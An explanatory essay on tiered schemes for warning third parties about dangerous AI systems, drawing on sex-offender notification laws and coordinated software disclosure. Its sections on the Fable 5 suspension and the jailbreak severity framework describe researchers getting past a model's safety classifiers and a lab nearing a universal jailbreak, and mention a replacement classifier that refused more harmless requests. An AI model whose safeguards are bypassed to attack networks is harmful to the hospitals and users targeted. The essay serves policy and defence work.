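# Telling Third Parties About Dangerous AI Systems: Tiers, Requests and Public Notification

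## What tiered disclosure is and which schemes it copies

In tiered disclosure, an official body that knows of a danger decides how serious it is and who could act on a warning, then tells each group as much as it needs. New Jersey has shared information about people convicted of sexual offences this way since the 1990s, and police in Britain do the same for people with a record of abusing children or partners. A similar scheme for AI would keep a record of systems judged dangerous, answer questions about them, and warn certain people who had not asked.

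Suppose a hospital is buying software to summarise patients' notes and draft replies to their messages, and a supplier offers two versions. One runs on H, an AI system that its developer keeps on its own computers. The other runs on W, an AI system that anyone can download and that the supplier has copied onto its own server. The hospital's safety officer has heard that a government laboratory found one of the two systems dangerous, but she does not know which one or why. As of December 2026, no government appears to run a scheme that answers third parties' requests about dangerous AI systems, so she has no obvious office to write to. Anyone designing such an office has to borrow from schemes for other dangers.

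### Models, systems and routes of disclosure

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what output each input produces. Training adjusts these weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It can teach a model the vocabulary of cardiology or remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

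A system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools like a web browser, and controls on who may log in. One model can be part of hundreds of systems. The difference between a model and a system matters when judging danger, because a filter may stop an answer that the bare model would give.

H is a hosted system, so it runs only on computers its developer or a contracted provider controls. Customers send text in and get text back, but they never receive the weights. W is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. When the supplier adds filters to W and sells the result to hospitals, it creates a new system that W's developer may never learn about.

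A known-dangerous system is one that a named body has judged, on stated evidence, to have caused serious harm or to be able to cause it. Third parties are everyone except that body and the system's developer, including hospitals, suppliers, patients, rival developers and newspapers. Information can reach them by three routes.

- In request-based disclosure, the safety officer asks about H and gets an answer.
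- In direct notification, the body finds out that the hospital uses H and rings the hospital unasked.
- In community notification, the body warns a whole group, such as all hospitals or the general public, without identifying the members one by one.

A tier is a class of recipients who get the same information under the same conditions. New Jersey uses the word slightly differently, for the offender's risk class, but that class determines who is notified, so the two uses mostly coincide. The two could differ for AI, where one dangerous system might call for a technical file to a regulator and two plain sentences to a hospital.

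### New Jersey's three levels

New Jersey enacted Megan's Law on 31 October 1994, about three months after a neighbour with earlier convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Her parents did not know of his record. The law requires offenders to register with the police and the authorities to tell other people about some of them. *Guidelines, procedures for notification* (2023), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires the state's Attorney General to write the detailed rules, with three levels of notification that depend on the risk of a further offence.

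The local prosecutor measures that risk with a scoring sheet. It has thirteen criteria, among them the degree of force, the age of the victim, the time since the last offence, the response to treatment and the stability of the person's housing and work. The prosecutor adds up the points and reads off the tier. The New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts' *Report on the Implementation of Megan's Law* (2023) gives the ranges and the number of people in each tier as of August 2023:

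| Tier | Points | People | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | below 37 | 4,954 (38%) | Police |
| 2, moderate risk | 37 to 73 | 7,502 (58%) | Police, schools, community organisations |
| 3, high risk | 74 to 111 | 511 (4%) | All of these, and members of the public likely to encounter the person |

So the most intrusive kind of warning, officers going from door to door, concerns one registrant in twenty-five.

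The tier determines the kind of recipient, and location then determines which specific ones are notified. Under the New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Guidelines for Law Enforcement* (2005), a school or household is "likely to encounter" an offender if it has a fair chance of doing so, which depends mainly on how close it is to the offender's home, workplace or places they regularly visit. Prosecutors may leave out elementary schools if all the past victims were adult women and nothing in the file points to offences against young children. If all the victims belonged to the offender's own household, prosecutors may leave out schools and community organisations in general, though perhaps not the school that a victim attends.

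Except in a few emergencies, the registrant is notified first. For tiers 2 and 3, the prosecutor serves written notice of the proposed tier and recipients, and the registrant has fourteen days to object. A judge must sign an order before any warning goes out, and the state has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not". The New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts counted 5,208 cases that went to a conference or hearing. The judge changed the prosecutor's tier in 1,054 of them, about a fifth, and all but 19 of those changes were downward, which meant warning fewer people than the prosecutor had proposed.

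Delivering the notices takes a lot of work. Officers first visit the address to confirm that the registrant lives, works or studies there. For tier 3, they then hand a notice to an adult in each household in the zone, who must sign a receipt and agree not to pass the notice on, post it or harass anyone. If the adult doesn't sign, the officer keeps the notice. School principals and the heads of community organisations sign similar forms and may show the notice only to staff who need it. A teacher who thinks somebody outside the school is in danger is supposed to call the police, who decide whether to tell that person.

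Despite the paperwork, the secrecy is limited. Since a second law in 2001, the State Police have also run a public website that lists the people in tier 3 and many of those in tier 2. A neighbour who refuses to sign the receipt can still look the man up there, and the New Jersey Attorney General allowed officers to say so at the door.

When a registrant moves house or changes jobs, the prosecutor goes back to court for a new list of recipients. The tier normally stays the same, since neither change alters what the person did.

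### The right to ask and the right to know

In New Jersey the prosecutor starts the process. Britain's two schemes let an ordinary person start it.

The older scheme covers people who may be a danger to children. It is known as Sarah's Law, after Sarah Payne, who was murdered in 2000, and it has run nationally since 2011. Under the police guidance, *Child sex offender disclosure scheme* (2023), anyone may ask about a person who has some contact with a named child. For example, a grandmother who is uneasy about her daughter's new boyfriend can contact the police and name the man and the child. Within 24 hours, officers check whether the child is in immediate danger. They then normally meet her, check her identity documents, ask what she already knows about him, and warn her that she risks prosecution if she has made something up. After that, they search their own records and consult other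 agencies, such as the probation service. The target for the whole inquiry is 28 days.

Her request must connect the man to a particular child. If he has no contact with the child and is unlikely to have any, the request does not proceed, so people cannot use the scheme to search for dangerous neighbours.

The police may tell someone about the man only if disclosure passes a three-stage test. They must reasonably conclude that disclosure is necessary to protect a child from a crime. There must be a pressing need for it. The interference with the man's rights, including his right to a private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, must also be necessary and proportionate. If he has convictions for sexual offences against children, poses a risk to this child, and disclosure is a proportionate way to manage that risk, the presumption is that the police will disclose.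 They can also rely on weaker material, such as a report that never led to a charge, but only after checking its source and credibility. They normally also ask for his side, unless doing so would raise the risk to the child, compromise an investigation or take too long.

The police give the answer to whoever is best placed to protect the child, here most likely the mother rather than the grandmother. They then tell the grandmother that there is no information to disclose to her, which is literally true and deliberately close to what she would hear if the man had a clean record. It would be a bad mistake for her to take this as reassurance, so officers must add that the absence of a disclosure does not mean the absence of a risk. The police tell the mother the facts in person and give her nothing on paper, in case it falls into the wrong hands. They ask her to sign a confidentiality undertaking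 but may still decide to tell her if she refuses, which is a softer rule than New Jersey's.

This process is the "right to ask". Under the "right to know", the police act without a request. For example, officers investigating another matter might discover that a convicted offender has begun a relationship with a woman who has young children. They then use the same test to decide whether to tell her.

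Clare's Law applies the same pair of routes to violence between partners. It is named after Clare Wood, whose former partner murdered her in 2009. All 43 police forces in England and Wales have had it since March 2014. The guidance, *Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme* (2023), uses A for the person who may be at risk, B for the person with the possible history of abuse, and C for a friend, relative or professional who asks on A's behalf. Normally A gets the answer. B may turn violent on learning that A has been to the police, so if officers want B's side of the story, they must first assess the risk to A, tell the applicant, and let the applicant withdraw.

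The police already had a common-law power to disclose, and the two British schemes only added a procedure for using it. Since the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, police must have regard to the guidance on Clare's Law, so a force needs a good reason to depart from it. A government could also start by adding a procedure for AI wherever its regulators already have powers to issue warnings.

If a patient at the hospital asked whether the software answering her messages was dangerous, she would be A and the software would be B. The person best placed to protect her would probably be the safety officer, who can switch it off. A hospital that copied the British rule exactly could therefore tell the safety officer and give the patient only a polite non-answer. Patients might reasonably object, because they can refuse to use the software, whereas a child cannot act on a warning about an adult in the house.

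### Disclosure of software flaws

In computer security, the custom is coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear about it first and the public hears after an agreed delay. A researcher who finds a way to log in to a program without a password tells the program's maker in private. They agree on a period, commonly ninety days, for the maker to write a repair. When it ends, one or both of them publish the flaw, ideally with the repair ready for users to install. The tiers here are stages in time, and everyone gets the information eventually. The delay is there because publishing a flaw that has no repair helps attackers more than users. It has a deadline because the maker might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. Waiting does users little good if nobody can write a repair or if they don't install it.

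### What these schemes take for granted

The schemes for people and the custom for software differ in a great many details, but they rest on much the same four assumptions.

These schemes assume one identifiable subject. British officers who cannot find a person in their records may ask the applicant for a photograph, tattoos, birthmarks or old addresses, because a warning about the wrong man harms him and protects nobody. Keeping a subject identifiable takes effort even when the subject is a person. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill*, updated in April 2026, sets out a new duty for registered sex offenders to give seven days' notice of a change of name, and a power for police to block new names on passports and driving licences. Several prominent cases in which offenders had changed their names prompted the measures. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according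 to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Software is identified by its product name and version number.

These schemes also assume a known location. New Jersey chooses whom to notify based on the registrant's address, and officers may not notify anyone in that area if the registrant has moved away and kept no tie to it. In Britain, offenders had to report a stay once it reached seven days, so some stayed at several addresses for just under seven days each. The new Act sets out to close that gap. Coordinated disclosure depends least on location, because nobody has to know where each copy of a program runs as long as updates or public notices reach the people running it.

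Tiered disclosure also needs a responsible person whom the authorities can reach. Registrants must report changes of address and job or face prosecution. By August 2023, New Jersey prosecutors had indicted 9,501 people for failure to register, and courts had convicted 6,724, according to the New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts. These numbers are large compared with the 14,710 registrations that the State Police reported, which suggests that a register stays accurate only while somebody enforces it. The warning goes to a principal, parent or partner who can act on it. For a software flaw, the responsible person is the maker.

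The last assumption is that the danger changes slowly. Most New Jersey registrants confirm their address once a year, and those whose behavior a court found repetitive and compulsive do so every 90 days. Registrants must wait at least 15 years before they can apply to leave the register. A British inquiry can take four weeks because a conviction on file at the start will still be there at the end. A software flaw also stays the same until someone changes the code.

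H fits the first three assumptions well. It has a name, it runs on known computers, and its developer can be reached, although the developer can also change it overnight. W fits them on the day of its release, but less well as other people copy and alter it.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Much of the procedure in the offender schemes protects the person whom the information concerns. The fourteen days, the judge, the Article 8 test and the warnings against vigilantes exist because disclosure can lead to someone losing a home or a job, or to something worse. In law a model has no private life or liberty, and vigilantes can't hurt it. A disclosure scheme for models could drop all these safeguards if the model's own interests were the only ones at stake.

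A right to object before the warning goes out still makes sense for AI. After a mistaken listing (the decision to enter a system in the record), H's developer could lose most of its customers in a week, and a correction a month later would not bring them all back. The evidence may contain trade secrets. Rivals have a motive to make false reports, much as a vindictive former partner has under the British schemes. The hospital has an interest too if it already relies on H and needs time to change over, and so do patients whose private messages may be part of the evidence of harm. But the right rests mainly on accuracy and commercial fairness, which are weaker grounds than a person's safety at home. It therefore seems reasonable to allow a developer less delay than New Jersey allows a registrant, at least when the danger is grave.

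Confidentiality in the offender schemes mainly protects the offender and, in Clare's Law, the person who asked. For an AI system, it may also have to protect the public from the contents of the warning. Neighbours who are told of a man's conviction do not learn how to commit his crime, but anyone who reads that W will write working code for breaking into hospital networks learns where to get that code. On this point, the software custom is a closer model than Megan's Law or the British schemes.

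A registrant also fills in his own forms, whereas a model cannot report that it has moved or changed its name. The law would therefore have to specify whether the developer, host or supplier must report these changes.

The offender schemes also start with most of the fact-finding done, because a criminal court has usually established what the person did before a prosecutor or police officer begins to assess the risk. AI systems have no criminal convictions, so the people running a scheme for them have to establish what the system did.

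## Deciding that an AI system is dangerous enough to list

The body that keeps the record could establish the facts about a system in six steps.

1. It gathers evidence, such as its own test results, reports from outside researchers and records of incidents.
2. It compares the system with what people can already get elsewhere.
3. It scores the severity of the danger on a published scale.
4. It shows the developer the evidence and hears the reply.
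5. It decides, and writes down its reasons and the exact version they apply to.
6. It sets a date for looking again.

The hearing comes from the law on offender registers. The comparison and the scale come from a draft an AI company published in July 2026. The American government had earlier forced one of the company's models off the market, when there was no agreed way to judge how dangerous it was.

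### Three grounds for listing

A system can belong in the record because of a measured capability, a safeguard that fails, or harm it has already done. Each of these reasons needs a different kind of evidence.

Testers measure a capability by watching the system do something dangerous under controlled conditions. A government laboratory might give H a replica of a hospital's network and find, before anyone has been hurt, that H can break into it unaided. Governments already publish some results of this kind about named models. The finding is about the underlying model, so it remains true if the developer adds a filter, although a good filter may make the system safe to sell.

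A system may be listed because somebody has got past its safeguards. H's developer may know that H can attack networks, train it to refuse such requests, and add a filter in case it complies. A technique that defeats these protections is called a jailbreak. The evidence for listing is a jailbreak demonstration that a second team can repeat. Developers can often block a particular jailbreak within weeks, so the listing may not need to last long.

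Harm already done is the closest equivalent to a conviction. Suppose H drafts a message that tells a patient to double a dose, and the patient does. The body then has to work out whether the cause was the model, the supplier's settings, the nurse who approved the message, or all three. It also has to estimate how often the same thing would happen across millions of messages, and one incident is little evidence of that.

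### Scoring severity

The draft of July 2026 is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, or CJS. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote it with advice from partners in the industry. It covers failed safeguards in cybersecurity only, and it rates one jailbreak at a time on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
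- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

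The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

Raters may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it because no repair is expected soon, or because the jailbreak has exposed a grave flaw in widely used software. This rule makes it harder for a developer to get its own score lowered, but the developer can still argue about capability gain before anyone calculates the score, and most disputes are likely to be about that.

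Discoverability matters for any scheme that sends out warnings, because describing a jailbreak in a notice to hospitals, for example, would make it easier to find and raise its score. The body can publish the level without describing the technique.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If one found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

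In this example the score falls because defenders have caught up. It would also fall if five other companies released models that could mount the same attack, although nobody would be any safer. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, none has much advantage over its rivals, but after ten releases attackers have far better tools. A record of the CJS level alone would not show this. The record could also include the test result (this version of H broke into the test network on this date), which does not go out of date in the same way.

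The comparison also works poorly when a system harms its own users. If H leaks patients' notes, the hospital gains nothing from learning that rival products leak them too. The comparison makes most sense for misuse by outsiders, who can choose whichever tool works best.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and everyone involved knew that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share this model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block anything resembling an attack. Anthropic hosts both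 models, so they resemble H.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, to help review the finding. According to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), the agency replied that it believed someone could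 strip away the guardrails.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

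The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

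Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with weaker models and found that several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. On these findings, the capability gain would be zero, and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

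The government based its case on the capabilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The official said anything at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could harden its own defences first. Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model despite knowing a jailbreak was possible, and had not honoured an executive order of 2 June on cooperation over advanced AI. Anthropic responded that the government had explicitly approved the release.

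Both sides could be right, because Anthropic was measuring what this jailbreak had produced and officials were worried about what the next one might produce. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, and anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat it. But because those flaws were easy to find, the comparison doesn't show how Fable 5 would perform on hard ones with its safeguards bypassed. Officials had some basis for their worry. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, who wrote on release day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. A neutral laboratory could have settled much of the disagreement by repeating Amazon's test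 on flaws that weaker models cannot find. If the National Security Agency ran such a test, it has not published the result.

On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards is odd, because the department had just issued an emergency order over them.

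Commerce sent its letter confidentially, so a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have learned only that the software had stopped working. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argued that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was, what would fix it and whether other models posed the same threat.

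### What the developer is owed

New Jersey's rule that a registrant can object before any warning goes out comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Doe v. Poritz* (1995). A convicted offender challenged Megan's Law soon after it passed. The court upheld the law six to one, but all seven justices agreed that he must have the chance of a hearing before the authorities warned schools or neighbours about him.

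The court asked whether the state was taking away anything that the constitution protects. Under federal law, damage to a person's reputation is not enough; the person must also show some further loss, a requirement that lawyers call "stigma plus". The US Supreme Court had decided this in the case of a man whom the police named on flyers as an "active shoplifter". The New Jersey court found that Doe met the requirement because he also lost privacy. It added that under the state's constitution, the damage to his reputation would have been enough.

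The court then had to decide how much procedure he was owed. Courts weigh the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A hearing would make the classification more accurate without seriously delaying it, so the court required one for tiers 2 and 3, but not for tier 1, where only the police are notified. It also wanted someone other than the prosecutor to review the decision, adding that this implied nothing about prosecutors' motives.

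A scheme for AI could copy several details of the ruling. The hearings are closed, which would also keep trade secrets and jailbreak methods confidential, but the courts must publish annual reports describing them. The judge can depart from the score, which the New Jersey Supreme Court later called "merely a useful guide". The state must also prove the facts behind the score. In *In the Matter of Registrant J.G.*, the court rejected a tier 2 classification because the state had not proved one of those facts by clear and convincing evidence.

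Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, considered what American law would require of a licensing system under which a developer needs official approval before releasing an AI model. They expect courts to weigh the same three factors, with the model's commercial value as the main private interest. A regulator that wanted to withdraw a licence would normally have to give notice, hold a hearing and leave the decision to someone impartial. In their closest precedent, *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider whether an uninsured driver was likely to be at fault for an accident before suspending the driver's licence.

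Emergencies are an exception. Courts have let officials seize diseased food before holding a hearing, and Mark and Scher think courts would probably let a regulator act first against a model that put the public in imminent danger. The regulator would also need clear authority from Congress. Its criteria could not be "arbitrary or capricious", so it would have to consider the relevant evidence, explain its decision and treat similar models alike.

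A listing is milder than the loss of a licence. A company has no private life of the kind that Doe had, so federal law might give it little protection against a warning that hurt only its reputation. That changes if the listing also stops people from buying the product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, dealt with roughly that situation. The case arose after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

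The court held that Anthropic was entitled to a fair process before the government acted, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping it. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three challenged actions. It had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its only justification. The court found the label arbitrary and found that officials were retaliating against a critic. This is one trial court's ruling about a label on a company, so it does not settle what a regulator owes the developer of a listed model. A careful body would still write down its reasons and compare the model's risk with that of other models before listing it.

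No court ruled on the Fable order itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item and remote access to it as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the customer.

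### Wrongful listing and failure to list

The justices in *Doe v. Poritz* said openly that the legislature, in passing Megan's Law, chose to risk unfairness to past offenders rather than harm to women and children who did not know about them. One can put rough numbers on the same choice for an AI system, though all the figures here are invented.

Suppose one in ten systems that reach the laboratory is dangerous. The laboratory's test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 systems, it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the test flags H, the chance that H is dangerous is therefore only one in two.

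Listing H wrongly would cost $60 million, counting the developer's lost sales and the hospitals' trouble in switching. If H is dangerous and stays off the record, it does $6 million of harm a week for the 50 weeks until the next review, or $300 million. Assume for simplicity that a listing prevents all of this harm. If *p* is the probability that H is dangerous, listing is the cheaper choice when

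*p* × 300 > (1 − *p*) × 60,

which means when *p* is above one in six. At one in two, H should go on the record.

The body could still hear the developer first. Let a hearing take two weeks and expose 80% of mistaken flags, and suppose for now that it never clears a dangerous system. The body could also list H provisionally and hold the hearing while the listing stands. In that case, a safe H that wins its hearing has already lost $30 million that a correction will not bring back. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on how fast a dangerous H does harm:

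| What the body does after H fails the test | Harm of $6m a week | Harm of $60m a week |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves H off the record | 150 | 1,500 |
| Lists H with no hearing | 30 | 30 |
| Holds the hearing, then lists | 12 | 66 |
| Lists provisionally, then holds the hearing | 18 | 18 |

It is better to hear the developer before listing H if the harm is the slower one, but the body should list H at once and hold the hearing straight afterwards if the harm is the faster one. The two approaches cost the same when the harm is $12 million a week. American law is similar in that it ordinarily requires a hearing first but makes an exception for diseased food.

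A hearing can also wrongly clear a dangerous system. If this happened with one dangerous system in twenty, the extra cost would be about $7 million with the slower harm, and a hearing would still be worthwhile. With the faster harm, the extra cost would be about $72 million, far more than the hearing saves. The body should therefore demand stronger evidence for clearing a system that has failed the test when the danger is graver.

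The table leaves out how wrong listings would affect trust in the record. A body that listed every system with at least a one-in-six chance of being dangerous would be wrong about most of its borderline cases. Hospitals would start to ignore the record, and a listing would then prevent much less than $300 million of harm. This is a reason to set the threshold well above one in six, or to state in each listing how sure the body is.

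### Appeal and delisting

A developer that appeals argues that the listing was wrong from the start, while one that applies for delisting argues that something has changed since. Someone who took no part in the listing decision should hear the appeal, and they should decide it quickly because most of the damage to a wrongly listed developer comes early.

The required change depends on why the system was listed. If a safeguard failed, the developer has to repair it, and the body should run its own tests of the repair, including variations on the original jailbreak. If the system caused harm, the developer has to show that it has removed the cause. A measured capability is harder to address. The developer can withdraw the model, put reliable safeguards around it, or wait until the capability no longer gives attackers anything new.

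The Fable 5 controls ended on somewhat different terms. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and on releases of future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A company could keep all of these promises about conduct while its model remained unsafe. The new classifier addressed Amazon's finding more directly. If the body publishes the required fix along with the listing, the developer knows what to do, and the body cannot easily add unrelated conditions later.

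Offenders in New Jersey cannot get off the register by showing that they pose no greater risk than any other member of the public. Appellate judges rejected that argument from one man in a ruling published by the New Jersey Courts. But a developer who showed the equivalent for H would have a strong case for removing a listing based on misuse by outsiders, because H's capability gain would be zero under the draft severity framework.

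The review date limits how long an error can last. Mark and Scher suggest that licences for AI models should lapse unless somebody renews them, and listings of hosted systems could do the same. A few weeks seems right for a failed safeguard and perhaps six months for a capability. W's developer can publish a repaired version, but the copies people have already downloaded will not change, so the old version's listing should not lapse merely because nobody renewed it. Fine-tuning can also bring back a danger that the developer had removed, so a delisting should cover only the exact version that the body tested.

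## Choosing who is told, how much and when

Once the body has listed a system, it has to choose whom to tell. In New Jersey this depends largely on the offender's risk class. For an AI system it can't depend largely on the severity level, because people who face the same danger can respond in very different ways. A company that hosts H can cut off a customer within minutes, a rival developer can check its own model for the same weakness, and a patient can ask for a human to answer her messages. Each group should get the information it needs to act, and none that it can't use.

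### Six tiers

The deadlines in this table are illustrative.

| Recipient | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and security agencies | Credible evidence, before any listing | The full technical file, including methods | 24 hours | Secret, except from agencies that need it |
| Hosts and companies that build on the model | Listing | Exact version, severity level, what to switch off or restrict | 24 hours after listing | May tell customers which products contain the model |
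| Defenders of likely targets | Listing for misuse by outsiders | Kind of attack, and which weaknesses to repair first | 72 hours | Free to share within their industry |
| Other developers | Listing for a fault their models may share | A test to run on their own models | 7 days | Written promise not to pass it on |
| People at risk, or whoever can protect them | A danger they can do something about | Product, harm and what to do, in plain words | 7 days | None |
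| The public | Every listing | Name, version, level, general reason, review date | 30 days | None, but no methods |

Regulators are told first because somebody has to decide whether the danger is an emergency, and that decision can't wait for the developer's hearing. Hosts are told next because they can reduce the harm on their own. Defenders are the people who protect what an attacker would target, such as a hospital's security staff and the makers of its software. Other developers can usually wait a week, which gives the listed system's developer time to repair the fault before its rivals learn how it works.

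The safety officer belongs to two of these tiers because her hospital is a likely target and she is the person best placed to protect its patients. If the listing concerns attacks on networks, the patients don't need to be told, since they can't act on a warning, but they should be told if H has been giving wrong doses.

Now suppose the government laboratory finds that H and W can each break into a replica of a hospital's network unaided. The danger is the same, but the tiers look different:

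| Recipient | H | W |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and security agencies | The file, plus the developer's logs of who has used H for what | The file, but no complete logs, since users run their own copies |
| Hosts and companies that build on the model | A few cloud companies and suppliers, whom the developer can name | Download sites, cloud companies and every supplier with a copy, many of them unknown |
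| Defenders of likely targets | 72 hours, while the developer restricts H | 24 hours, because attackers may already have W |
| Other developers | The test, after H's developer has had a week | The test at once, since there is no central repair to wait for |
| People at risk, or whoever can protect them | The safety officer, through the supplier's customer list | The safety officer, if her supplier admits to using W |
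| The public | After the repair, or 30 days | After defenders have had about a week |

Delay is more useful for H, because its developer can use those 30 days to add a filter that protects everyone at once. For W, the delay only gives defenders time to repair their own networks, and it should end when they have had a fair chance to do so.

A leak becomes more likely as a tier grows. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 10% for ten companies that host H, and more than 99% for 500 suppliers with copies of W. The body should therefore write its notice to those suppliers on the assumption that it will become public.

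### A coordinator for reports of dangerous capabilities

The tiers depend on someone collecting the evidence and knowing which agency needs it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government office to do this. Dual-use capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software, can serve both attackers and defenders. The proposal adapts the practice of coordinated disclosure used for software flaws.

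The reporting system has three roles. Finders discover the dangerous capability, and may be developers, hired testers, independent researchers or government laboratories. The coordinator receives their reports, works out what kind of danger each one describes and sends it to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI companies and other businesses, such as those that make DNA to order. A single office takes reports so that finders know whom to tell, but many agencies respond because no single one understands both pathogens and power grids.

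In the proposal's first worked example, a company finds partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the test and warns the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Over the next year, agencies use the model to find flaws in the country's infrastructure so the owners can repair them. When a hostile state then builds a similar model, its attacks achieve little.

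The good outcome depends on only the defenders having the model for a year. They could have that year with H if nobody steals its weights, but with W only if its developer reported the capability and held back the release.

The second example comes closer to W. It concerns an open-source tool for biological design, which users can fine-tune on data about pathogens. Researchers testing a new version before release find that it has become much better at designing viruses. One suggested response is to ask the developer to restrict access to people at recognised institutions, but this wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. The other suggested responses, such as DNA companies improving their screening of orders and health agencies using the tool to design vaccines, don't require anyone to control the tool, so they suit open-weight models much better.

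Each report would identify the developer and the model, give the results of all dangerous-capability tests, describe the protections in place, and state the amount and location of the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves would want them. O'Brien and colleagues point to the deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, which are one hour for federal agencies and 72 hours for infrastructure companies.

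O'Brien and colleagues would sort reports by the action required, as CISA already does for software flaws with categories such as "track", "attend" and "act". They prefer this to a severity score from 1 to 10, which makes sense for tiers, since a hospital can use "restrict this by Friday" more easily than a 7. But the categories still need numerical definitions. In the proposal's example, one official takes "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another takes it to mean a thousand.

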